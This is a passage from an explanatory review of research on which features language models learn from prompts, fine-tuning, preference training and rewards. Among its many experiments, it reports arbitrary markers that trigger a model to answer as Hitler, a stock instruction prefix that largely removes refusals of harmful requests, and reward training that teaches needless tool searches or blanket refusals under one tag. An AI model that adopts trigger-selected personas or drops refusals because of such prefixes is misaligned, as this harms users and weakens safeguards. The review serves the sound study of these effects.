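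Performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all models, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from elsewhere did more damage, usually lowering performance by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the researchers scored the labels directly, but hardly at all when they used the reverse method. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by giving the model the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format.

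There are two reasons for caution. Several of the models scored little better than chance on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so incorrect labels could hardly lower their scores. The averages also hide exceptions. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, by nearly 14 points.

Random labels are also a mild corruption. With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so the demonstrations give no net evidence for or against the labels' usual meaning. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, went further and flipped the labels in the prompt, marking every good review "negative" and every bad one "positive", but left the test labels unchanged. A model that ignores the demonstrations keeps its accuracy, and one that follows them drops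 below 50%.

With 32 demonstrations, text-davinci-002's average accuracy over six tasks fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model followed the flipped labels most of the time. Accuracy for Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The GPT-3 base models fell only to about chance, so the flipped examples had weakened the labels' ordinary meaning without replacing it.

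A second experiment used "foo" and "bar" as labels, so models could not rely on the labels' ordinary meanings. Smaller models lost much more accuracy than larger ones. On one natural language inference task, PaLM with 8 or 62 billion weights did no better than chance, and only the version with 540 billion did well.

The two papers disagree less than their main claims suggest. Min and colleagues tested nothing larger than GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues count every version of GPT-3 as "small". That label is somewhat circular, since they apply it to the 175-billion-parameter version because it behaved like the small ones. PaLM is better evidence for an effect of size, since its three versions had the same training data. Even so, GPT-3's drop to chance means that its answers did depend on the labels in the prompt. The strong reading of the 2022 result, that models ignore the pairing of inputs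 and labels, is therefore false for one of the models Min and colleagues used.

The instruction-tuned versions of PaLM never fell below chance when the labels were flipped, although they learned the labels "foo" and "bar" better than the original models did. Instruction tuning seems to have increased the models' reliance on the labels' ordinary meaning more than it improved their learning from the examples. But text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, and it followed flipped labels more than any PaLM model did, so the effect must depend on the details of training.

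Later results favour the view that labels matter. Min and colleagues mention a follow-up by Kim and co-authors in which reversed labels substantially lowered classification performance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared correct and flipped labels for LLaMA and Falcon, two families of openly published models, using the longest prompts each could take. Over 100 runs per comparison, the models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels if they had beaten chance with the correct ones.

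Researchers cannot tell from flipped labels which feature a model uses, so they have to add an incidental feature to the examples to test whether the model can use it instead of the relevant one.

### Planting a cue in the prompt

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, added a meaningless cue to demonstrations with one of the labels. For example, every positive review in a prompt of four might end with "This is a shortcut." They then added the same sentence to *negative* test reviews. A model that goes by the cue will call these positive. The researchers used six models, and for each dataset they averaged over the ten prompts that had worked best without a cue. Accuracy on one set of film reviews, in per cent, was:

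| Model | Original test | One common word as cue | Sentence as cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50.2 | 50.0 | 46.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 63.3 | 12.2 | 15.2 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion weights | 90.1 | 84.3 | 68.3 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 86.1 | 85.3 | 58.8 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 93.5 | 85.0 | 69.9 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 96.0 | 75.4 | 62.3 |

The cue did little harm unless it was in both the demonstrations and the test reviews. On the review datasets, adding it only to the demonstrations changed accuracy by less than about 6.5 points, often upwards, and adding it only to the test reviews changed accuracy by less than 4. The large drops therefore come from the association between the cue and the label. GPT-2 large, the smallest model in the random-label experiments, loses little accuracy when labels are random, yet it can still pick up a pairing from the prompt if the pairing is conspicuous enough.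 It may simply have matched the ending to an earlier text and copied that text's label.

Subtler cues worked too. When all the examples with one label were in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible, the models used that style to predict the label. A cue at the end of the text did more harm than one at the start or in a random position, and repeating it strengthened the effect. In prompts of eight demonstrations, a cue in one of them lowered accuracy more than a cue in four. The paper presents this as a sign of how readily models pick up shortcuts, but it does not explain why a less consistent association should have a larger effect.

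Tang and colleagues also claim that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but their results are mixed. On the film reviews in the table, the largest OPT model had the largest drops in its family. On a second set of film reviews, it lost slightly less than the smallest with the one-word cue (15.6 points against 16.2), and with the sentence cue on product reviews it lost 34.6 points against 49.8. When the models had to pick out a director's name that the demonstrations had marked with a cue, the drop was 15.6 points for the smallest OPT model and 6.6 for the largest. A more accurate model also has more accuracy to lose, which would exaggerate any effect of size.

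Planted cues are perfectly reliable within the prompt. Cues in ordinary datasets are rarer and less consistent, and Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) found in *Mind the instructions* that these matter much less. They drew demonstrations from datasets with known spurious correlations, covering natural language inference, paraphrase identification and question answering. They then tested models on those datasets and on others built to lack the correlations. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the datasets with the correlations. On the datasets without them, LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and instruction-tuned versions of those models, lost a much smaller share of their performance than RoBERTa did.

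Some of the remaining loss came from the difficulty of the test questions. When the researchers kept the test set fixed and changed only the source of the demonstrations, the gap for in-context learning almost disappeared, while the fine-tuned models still did far worse with the flawed examples. The prompted models scored lower overall, though, so their stable scores do not mean they had mastered the tasks.

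Much of the contrast with planted cues is probably due to how often the model sees a cue. If a telltale word occurs in 2% of a dataset's examples, a prompt with sixteen of them has a 28% chance of containing it, while a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples contains it about 200 times. A user who picks demonstrations at random from a large and varied collection is therefore fairly safe from rare cues, but not from one that appears throughout the collection, such as a difference in style.

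Weber and colleagues then looked for other incidental influences by running the models in 1,536 set-ups that varied factors such as the number of demonstrations, the balance of their labels and the wording of the instructions. They measured how often a model's answers agreed between set-ups, correcting for chance agreement. Differences among the demonstrations had small but reliable effects. The wording of the instruction attached to the test question had by far the largest effect, and that effect varied greatly between set-ups, even though the alternative wordings asked for the same thing.

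### Length

Length is a realistic feature to test because every text has one, so nobody needs to plant it. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) built prompts from eight of the longest examples with one label and eight of the shortest with the other. They used seven datasets and five models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights, and sorted the test cases by length into six equal groups. If the prompt paired "paraphrase" with long texts, a model that had picked up the association should recognise long paraphrases more reliably than short ones. All five model families showed this pattern.

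The bias usually appeared at around eight demonstrations and grew with more demonstrations, up to 32. Each added pair of examples had to be less extreme in length than the last, so the average length difference between the two classes shrank even as the bias grew. On one inference dataset, an average difference of about three words was enough to produce the bias. Among OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights, size had no consistent effect.

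With planted cues, more demonstrations had the opposite effect. Tang and colleagues found smaller drops as they went from two demonstrations to eight. One possible reason is that an odd sentence stands out even in a single example, whereas any two texts differ in length, so the difference looks like a pattern only across several examples. Extra demonstrations may then mainly help with the real task when the cue is planted, and strengthen the shortcut when the cue is length.

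The length result also seems to conflict with the GPT-3 experiments, where both models strongly preferred sentiment to length. The tasks may explain the difference. Schoch and Ji report their main results on two deliberately hard datasets, one for inference and one for paraphrases, and a model that struggles with the real distinction is more likely to use length. The two papers also measure different things. Accuracy that varies with length shows that length has *some* influence, even if the model mostly uses the intended feature.

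Demonstrations in the prompt can also reduce a length bias that a model learned in fine-tuning. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned models on 200 examples with the same link between length and label, then gave them sixteen demonstrations in the prompt. Randomly chosen demonstrations largely removed the bias, while demonstrations with the opposite link gave the models the opposite bias. Balancing the demonstrations is therefore a better way to correct for length than reversing the link. Random selection balances them only if length and label are unrelated in the collection they are drawn from.

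### How many examples does it take?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for the point at which examples overcome a model's leaning. They treat the model as if it held odds between its default behaviour and a new one, and let each demonstration of the new behaviour shift those odds, as in the refund shop. They add one departure from Bayes' rule, which is that later examples count for less than earlier ones. After N demonstrations, the probability of the new behaviour is

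$$P(N) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha})}}$$

where b is the logarithm of the prior odds in favour of the new behaviour, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra examples lose their force. If α is 0, every example counts equally. The probability passes one half when the evidence cancels the prior, at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

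Suppose, for illustration, that the prior odds are 99 to 1 against the new behaviour, so that b is about −4.6, and that γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The switch comes at 21 demonstrations. The probability of the new behaviour is 15% after eight demonstrations, 19% after ten and 85% after 40. Without discounting, five demonstrations would be enough. Prior odds of about 10,000 to 1 would move the switch to around 84. Discounting of this kind would help explain why eight conflict cases changed GPT-3's preferences so little, although nobody has fitted the formula to those experiments.

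In the main test, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, whether it would say a given statement. The demonstrations showed the answers a particular character would give, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a person who thinks life has no meaning. The right answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the rest, so the model could not do well by always giving the same answer. As the researchers added up to 128 demonstrations, the model's answers hardly changed at first, then shifted quickly towards the character's, and finally levelled off.

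The researchers also changed the model's leaning directly by adding a vector for the character to its internal state. This made the model switch after fewer or more examples, much as a different value of b would. They added a term for the vector to the formula, fitted it at some vector strengths, and used it to predict the answers at others. The predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98.

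An S-shaped curve with several adjustable parameters can fit many datasets, so the predictions for new vector strengths are more persuasive than the fit itself. Those predictions are for averages over many prompts, and Bigelow and colleagues note that the formula fits averages better than individual answers. The researchers considered only two alternatives at a time. In all their prompts, the demonstrations consistently supported the new behaviour, so each one resembles a conflict case, and the experiments did not test underspecified demonstrations.

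The experiments bear on the dispute over labels. In one, the researchers permuted the words "positive", "neutral" and "negative" as labels for financial sentences, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar curve. A fairly small instruction-tuned model can therefore adopt new meanings for familiar labels if the prompt is long enough. Whether a model can follow flipped labels may depend partly on how many examples it gets.

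### When an arbitrary tag selects the behaviour

Berczi, Kim and colleagues applied the same formula to prompts filled with harmless facts about Adolf Hitler in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a preliminary report posted to an online forum in 2026. The facts were in the first person, for example that the speaker was born in Austria near the German border. After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time when they asked for its name, parents and birthplace. Its answers to unrelated questions also became more objectionable.

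They then mixed these facts with an equal number of ordinary answers from an AI assistant, and put start and end markers, which have no connection with Hitler, around the Hitler facts only. When a new question had the markers, the model answered as Hitler nearly every time, but otherwise it stayed closer to its usual self. Moving the markers to the ordinary answers reversed the pattern, so the markers were controlling whether the model answered as Hitler.

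Following the markers was reasonable, since the prompt contained two ways of answering and the markers were the best guide to which one a new question called for. The experiment is better evidence that an arbitrary feature can easily become such a guide than that models prefer arbitrary features to meaningful ones. It is unclear how deeply the examples change the model. A reader who tried something similar found that the model often commented on the pattern and described the person it pointed to. The researchers replied that they had seen this too, and that the effect in prompts is "largely role-play".

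A related test suggests that examples in a prompt influence a model mainly when they carry the same markers as the question. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to take on the Hitler character only when the markers were present, and then put ordinary assistant answers in the prompt. When those answers had markers around them, the share of marked questions on which the model identified as Hitler fell from 60% to 0%. When they had no markers, the share rose to 72%. If each figure is based on about 100 answers, as in the team's other tests, chance could explain the rise but not the fall.

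The biographical facts also had this effect on Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B, though its strength varied. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names did not produce the effect, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues think examples can bring out a character only if earlier training has made it familiar. This pattern resembles the contrast between topic and punctuation in GPT-3.

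A limited search found no studies that repeated the GPT-3 feature comparisons or the planted-cue experiments on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from the Qwen experiments in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, where ambiguous demonstrations lowered accuracy even in a model labelled 235B, far larger than any in the length experiments. But accuracy alone does not show which rule the models followed when they were wrong, so it remains unclear whether today's models favor sentiment over punctuation, as GPT-3 did, or are misled by a stray sentence, as OPT was.

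## Which features do fine-tuned models pick up?

A fine-tuning set can hold thousands of examples, so a model can learn from patterns too faint to show up in a prompt. Early evidence came from natural language inference. To build two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers gave paid online workers a sentence and asked for three more: one that must be true given the first, one that might be true and one that can't be. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences alone. Without the original sentences, the classifier should do no better than always giving the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. It got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right.

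The workers' habits left patterns in the data, which the paper calls annotation artefacts. To contradict a sentence, workers often wrote "nobody" or "never". They also often mentioned cats, probably because so many of the photographs used for SNLI showed dogs. To write something that had to be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal". They may have got that idea from the instructions, where the sample answer for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors".

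Models given both sentences benefited from these traces too. The best of the three that Gururangan and his co-authors tested correctly answered 93.4% of the SNLI questions that the simple classifier had got right and 72.7% of those it had got wrong. Since 72.7% is more than twice what guessing would give, this model must also have used the original sentence.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for a strict form of the word-overlap shortcut, in which a model predicts that a sentence follows from any other sentence containing all its words. They built a test set called HANS, in which this shortcut gives the wrong answer for half the examples. One such example pairs "The actor was paid by the judge" with "The actor paid the judge", which uses only words from the first sentence but does not follow from it. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT,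 were almost always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. On the other half, they mostly scored below 10%, although random guessing would score 50%.

BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Other tests had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the training data. MultiNLI had 2,158 examples that supported the shortcut and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, only the first sentence contained a negation, so a model could have fit those using the word "not" and kept the shortcut.

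### One number for each feature

Both of these papers looked for shortcuts in existing datasets. The feature-strength study instead compared features in pairs, using training examples in which both features predicted the label perfectly. Its 37 features, each with two values, included language (Spanish or English), leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters), emotional tone, hedging, lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). The researchers could build examples for 663 pairs and trained on both ways of matching the two features' values, for a total of 1,326 comparisons. They ran most of these on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model.

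In one contest, the training passages were Spanish code, labelled X, and English prose, labelled Y. The conflict cases were Spanish prose and English code, and the fine-tuned model labelled them by language. One of Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the passages, and another checked that each passage had the intended features.

The researchers found that they could summarise the contests by giving each feature a single number, its strength:

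$$\Delta_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

Here Δ is the average log-odds by which the model follows feature A over feature B on the conflict cases, and s_A and s_B are the two features' strengths. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, in that each player has one rating and the gap between two ratings predicts the result. If language had a strength of 12, code 5 and hedging 3 (invented numbers), the formula would predict that language beats code by a log-odds of 7, or about 1,100 to 1. It would also predict that language beats hedging by 9 and code beats hedging by 2, even if nobody had tested those pairs.

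To test the formula, the researchers left out one pair at a time, estimated the strengths from the rest and predicted the missing result. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of the fine-tuned pairs. A predictor based on the words in the passages scored about 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time.

Leetspeak and language, which affect a whole passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one test of emotional tone against lying, the model classified an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that "Emperor Neptune VII" had installed clockwork engines beneath the Atlantic to drive the tides. The model grouped it with the unemotional texts at log-odds of 5.6, or about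 270 to 1. A lie detector trained on examples that also differ in tone may therefore learn to detect tone instead.

A small model might fail to detect lies, so the researchers repeated the tests of these features on Qwen3.6-27B, which is about sixteen times as large. All the features became stronger, but only harmful advice became much stronger.

### Naming the intended feature

The researchers also tried telling the model which feature to use. In one prompt, for example, they told it to classify passages by how many specific figures each contained and to ignore everything else. Compared with a neutral prompt, naming a feature made the fine-tuned model rely on it more in the large majority of cases. These included most cases where the model had favoured a competing feature, although such a shift is not always large enough to reverse the preference. The model relied less on some of the strongest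 features, such as leetspeak, when they were named, perhaps because there was little room for an increase.

On the 27B model, naming worked well even for lying, so that model can recognise lies. Its weak response to them without an instruction therefore looks more like a feature bias than an inability. The evidence doesn't show which explanation applies to the smaller model.

### Where a single number fails

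Reversing how two features are paired sometimes changes which one a model learns, which would not happen if each feature had a fixed strength. When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it learned mood. When they paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, it learned confidence. The learned feature also changed when they reversed the pairing of sycophancy with hedging, and of sycophancy with the use of parentheses. This did not happen for every pair of related features, and the researchers found no rule that predicts when it does.

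When models favored one feature only slightly over another, the result was also unstable. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature they favored. Making the less favored feature more obvious in the examples reversed 58% of these near-ties, but it did not reverse strong preferences.

The ranking was fairly similar for other models. Four models from three families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, had rank correlations with Qwen3-1.7B of between 0.82 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. A smaller test put the examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. Over 32 pairs, the correlation with the fine-tuned results was about 0.63, and the winning margins were about a sixth as large. Qwen3-1.7B could barely do the task from a prompt, so this test is weak evidence on whether prompting and fine-tuning favour the same features.

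The researchers have serious doubts about their own work. People designed the experiments and wrote the report, but AI systems did most of the work in between and often misunderstood their instructions. Nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think at least one of their conclusions is more likely than not to be wrong, although they put the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%. They worry most about the machine-written passages. If the lies in them were too subtle, for instance, the experiments would understate the effect of lying. The passage about the tides eases this worry somewhat, because its lies are obvious.

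### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied a feature that, unlike those so far, most readers would miss, which is the order of the parts of speech in a sentence. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both have the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. In the paper's opening example, a model answers both with "France".

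For a controlled test, the researchers took facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, its own sentence pattern. They kept the wording neutral, along the lines of "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an openly published model, on about 21,600 such sentences. Then they tested each fact with its usual pattern and with a pattern borrowed from another subject area. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the instruction-tuned versions:

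| Prompt | 1B, usual | 1B, borrowed | 7B, usual | 7B, borrowed | 13B, usual | 13B, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 93 | 42 | 92 | 51 | 94 | 40 |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 91 | 40 | 91 | 43 | 93 | 42 |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 90 | 41 | 90 | 49 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words in the same pattern | 24 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 13 | 24 |
| Same meaning in a new pattern | 53 | 44 | 75 | 63 | 84 | 50 |

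Changing the pattern roughly halved accuracy for familiar wording, and larger models did no better. Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, so the models' answers depended little on what the sentence said about the two names. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning.

The row for random words complicates this conclusion. Those prompts keep the grammatical pattern, so a model that relied on the pattern alone should answer them well, but accuracy was at most 24% with the usual pattern. The models seem to have needed some of the familiar wording too. Relying on the form of the sentence was also reasonable, because the wording was so neutral that the form was often the best clue to whether the answer should be a country or a genre. A borrowed pattern may therefore have led the models to the wrong kind of fact.

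The researchers then looked for the same problem in existing models, using tasks from FlanV2, a public instruction-tuning collection. On a task about the sentiment of tweets, they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on "in-domain" instructions and 48% on "cross-domain" ones, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 69% and 36%. However, the researchers counted an instruction as in-domain for a given tweet if the model had already answered correctly with its original wording. Instructions that worked before will tend to do better after light rewording than instructions that failed, whatever the model has learned about syntax. The researchers call the GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether OpenAI trained the model on FlanV2.

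The same study also tested whether sentence patterns affect refusals. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when a stock instruction from a reasoning dataset came before each request. When synonyms replaced words in that instruction but its grammar stayed the same, the model still refused 35.7%. The exact wording therefore mattered far more than the pattern. The stock instruction also sets a different task, so some of the non-refusals may not have been real compliance.

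### Learning from preferred answers

All the training described so far has been supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce a given output. Developers often then train the model on judgements about answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single answers marked as good or bad.

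Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared the three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. They made nine training sets, each with its own artificial regularity, such as a date in every correct answer. The regularity affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers at each level for seven of the sets:

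| Task and regularity | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: certain common words in correct solutions | 55 → 57 | 78 → 78 | 80 → 81 |
| Maths: all answers between 1 and 5 | 54 → 64 | 79 → 78 | 80 → 75 |
| Questions on a passage: a keyword in correct answers | 47 → 47 | 31 → 31 | 31 → 31 |
| Questions on a passage: a date in correct answers | 40 → 42 | 31 → 30 | 30 → 32 |
| Questions on a passage: answer late in the passage | 44 → 32 | 31 → 30 | 30 → 29 |
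| Questions on a passage: "no answer" always correct | 47 → 11 | 31 → 28 | 31 → 20 |
| Writing under constraints: a three-word vocabulary | 39 → 33 | 40 → 37 | 38 → 40 |

(On the other two writing tasks, most models scored close to zero at both levels.)

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are more robust in maths and that SFT is better for questions on a passage. The gaps between the methods are large, but most are about as large when 10% of the training examples contain the regularity as when 90% do, so the regularity is unlikely to be the cause. SFT even improved in maths as the regularity became more common. SFT also went through the data three times, with a learning rate four to seven times higher, while DPO and KTO went through it once. The preference methods may look more robust partly because they changed the models less.

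Accuracy also doesn't reliably show which feature a model has learned, because a correct answer still counts as correct when the model adds a needless date. The fall to 11% also has a simple explanation, since SFT had taught the models to say "no answer" in 90% of cases.

The feature-strength study compared the two methods more directly, but only with an earlier set of 21 features. It trained models to behave differently on two classes of passage, for example cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other, then checked which feature triggered each behaviour when the features conflicted. For pairs with a clear difference in strength, the behaviour followed the stronger feature about 90% of the time under both SFT and DPO. On this evidence, training on preferred answers (DPO) instead of demonstrations (SFT) has little effect on which feature a model learns.

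### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used a common version that compares several attempts at the same question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward only for a correct final answer.

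The researchers added an irrelevant cue to every factual question. In one run, the cue was a request to put the final answer between "answer" tags. In others, it was a made-up web-index label or the tag "reference". These examples are underspecified, because both the subject of the question and the cue predict when a search will help. A maths problem with the cue is a conflict case. The table gives the search rate on maths problems, in per cent:

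| Cue in training | Harder maths, with cue | Harder maths, without | School maths, with cue | School maths, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for answer tags | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Web-index label | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |

Before training, the model hardly ever searched on these problems, with or without the cues, so it must have learned the connection. In most cases it still went by the subject of the question, since even the largest figure is well below half. But the cue had a real influence, and ordinary testing could easily miss it. With the web-index label, the model's accuracy on school maths was 83.0%, against 84.4% without, although it was searching about 40 times as often. It could search, ignore the results and still earn the full reward. (With answer tags, accuracy did fall, from 93.4% to 81.6%.)

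Cues for Python had almost no such effect. When the researchers marked the maths problems with code-related text, such as the header of a programming notebook, the model did not start running Python on factual questions from the same source as its training questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model never got better at the maths. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its maths accuracy stayed between 45% and 50%. They suggest that a cue can become linked to a tool only if the model has learned to use that tool well, which would mean that more capable agents are more vulnerable. However, the evidence for this is limited because it comes from only two tools.

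In a further experiment, the researchers added the code-related cues to the factual questions. Each cue predicted a search perfectly, and the model learned to search, but the cues raised the search rate on maths by at most 3.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that a cue works best when its meaning fits the tool. That makes sense for "reference", but the request for answer tags has no obvious connection with searching, so they attribute its effect to its frequent use in systems that look things up. The request was also the only one of these cues to come at the end of the question, where planted cues did the most harm in the experiments by Tang and colleagues.

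The effect depended on how reliable the cue was. When 80% or more of the training questions with answer tags were factual, the tags raised the search rate on harder maths by 12 to 22 points. At 70% the effect disappeared. The researchers call this a possible threshold, but they ran each condition only once, for 30 training steps. At 50%, where the cue carried no information, they measured a difference of 2.1 points, which roughly indicates the level of noise.

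### The same question under two tags

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at questions it never sees in training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues showed this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), using school science questions that began with "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The questions were the same under both tags.

First, they used supervised fine-tuning to teach a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, to play two characters. "Alice" correctly answers questions with tag A and refuses those with tag B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name. After training on equal numbers of examples of each character, the model began about half its answers with each name, whichever tag the question had. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions with tag A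 only. Accuracy on tag A rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on tag B fell from 40% to zero. Training on tag B instead had the opposite effect.

The paper explains this by treating the model as a weighted mixture of the two characters:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = w_{\text{Alice}}\,\pi_{\text{Alice}}(y \mid x) + w_{\text{Bob}}\,\pi_{\text{Bob}}(y \mid x)$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to question x, and the weights w add up to 1. Let r be Alice's average reward on tag A, where Bob earns nothing because he refuses. If training adjusts only the weights, by gradient ascent on the expected reward, it follows from the paper's equations that

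$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_{\text{Alice}}}{w_{\text{Bob}}} = 2\,w_{\text{Alice}}\,w_{\text{Bob}}\,r.$$

The right-hand side is positive as long as both characters have some weight, so Alice's weight keeps growing relative to Bob's. Suppose each character gets 60% right on its own tag. At equal weights, the model scores 30% on each tag. Once Alice has all the weight, it scores 60% on tag A and 0% on tag B. In a preliminary run that sampled answers at random from the model's probabilities, accuracy on tag A also rose from 30% to 60%. Accuracy started higher in the main experiment because the researchers always took the most likely answer, which magnifies small differences between the weights.

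The model had learned to answer as Alice, who refuses questions under tag B. It had not lost its knowledge of science, since the questions under the two tags were identical. Barzdukas and colleagues found the same pattern with three other models, including one with 27 billion weights, and with two different sets of questions in place of the tags.

They also built a version with years as tags. They trained a model to imitate characters who stop answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026, then applied reinforcement learning, first to questions labelled 2025 and then to questions labelled 2026. Each round improved accuracy on the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. This was almost certain to happen, because none of the characters answered questions labelled 2027.

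These experiments show that rewards on one kind of question can bring out a distinction that the model already makes, even when the reward is unrelated to that distinction. They do not show that a model will treat two tags as separate tasks without being trained to. The researchers had used SFT to teach the model that distinction, and they describe the set-up as deliberately artificial.

### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

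In supervised training, the examples supply the output, so a model can learn a behaviour it has never produced. It can also learn to associate the output with any feature that helps predict it. This is how Gemma learned to refuse science questions according to their tag and BERT learned to rely on shared words.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. A cue becomes a shortcut if it prompts behaviour that earns rewards, which may be why the search cues became shortcuts and the Python cues did not. When only the final answer is rewarded, an unnecessary search isn't penalised. Demonstrations do specify the steps before the answer, but a model will copy an unnecessary search from them as readily as a useful one.

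These experiments don't show whether either kind of training is more prone to shortcuts. Yang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on demonstrations with the same cues, and Shuieh and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning of this kind. In the two-tag experiment, further SFT on Alice's answers alone might have suppressed Bob just as thoroughly. A fair comparison would train models with both methods on the same questions and cues, to similar accuracy, and then test them on the same conflict cases.

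## Why does one feature win over another?

Psychologists studied this problem in animals before researchers studied it in neural networks. In the standard experiment, an animal first learns that a light comes before food. The experimenter then presents a tone together with the light before the food. When the tone is later played alone, the animal hardly responds, although food had followed the tone every time. Leon Kamin, who made the effect famous in the late 1960s, called it *blocking*.

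Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking with a rule in which animals learn only from surprise. After each trial, the strength V of the association between cue i and the food changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big).$$

Here αᵢ is the cue's salience (how noticeable it is), β is a learning rate that depends on the food, and λ is the greatest total association that the food can support. The sum covers every cue present on the trial. Once the light's association has reached λ, the term in brackets is zero, so the tone gains no association.

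Two new cues that always appear together also compete. Suppose their saliences are 0.4 and 0.1, and β and λ are both 1. The first trial gives them strengths of 0.4 and 0.1. That leaves an error of 0.5, so the second trial adds 0.2 and 0.05. The strengths level off at 0.8 and 0.2. Both cues predict the food perfectly, but their strengths end in a 4 to 1 ratio because each trial uses the same error to update both cues in proportion to their salience.

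Some psychologists dispute that the weaker cue goes unlearned. Under Ralph Miller's comparator hypothesis, the animal learns about both cues, and they compete only when it responds. The same question arises for language models, which might ignore a feature because they never learned it or because another feature outweighs it when they respond.

### The same competition in gradient descent

Fine-tuning adjusts weights by gradient descent, which also learns from error. Logistic regression is the simplest case. Code the refund requests with damage as +1 or −1 and method of payment as +2 (card) or −2 (cash). The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and approves if the score is positive. Starting from zero, each update changes a weight by the average over the file of

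$$\eta\,(1-p)\,y\,x_i,$$

where xᵢ is the feature's value, y is +1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal, p is the probability that the model gave to the correct decision, and η is the step size, here 1.

If damage and payment both match every decision, the first update gives damage a weight of 0.5 and payment a weight of 1. The weights stay in that 1 to 2 ratio however long training lasts. Payment's values are also twice as large, so it contributes four times as much to the score, the same 4 to 1 ratio as between the two cues. For a damaged item bought with cash, the contributions after one update are +0.5 and −2, so the model refuses.

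Now suppose that damage (the decisive feature) is always right but payment matches only 80% of the decisions. The first update still favours payment, with contributions of 0.5 and 1.2. Later updates reverse this:

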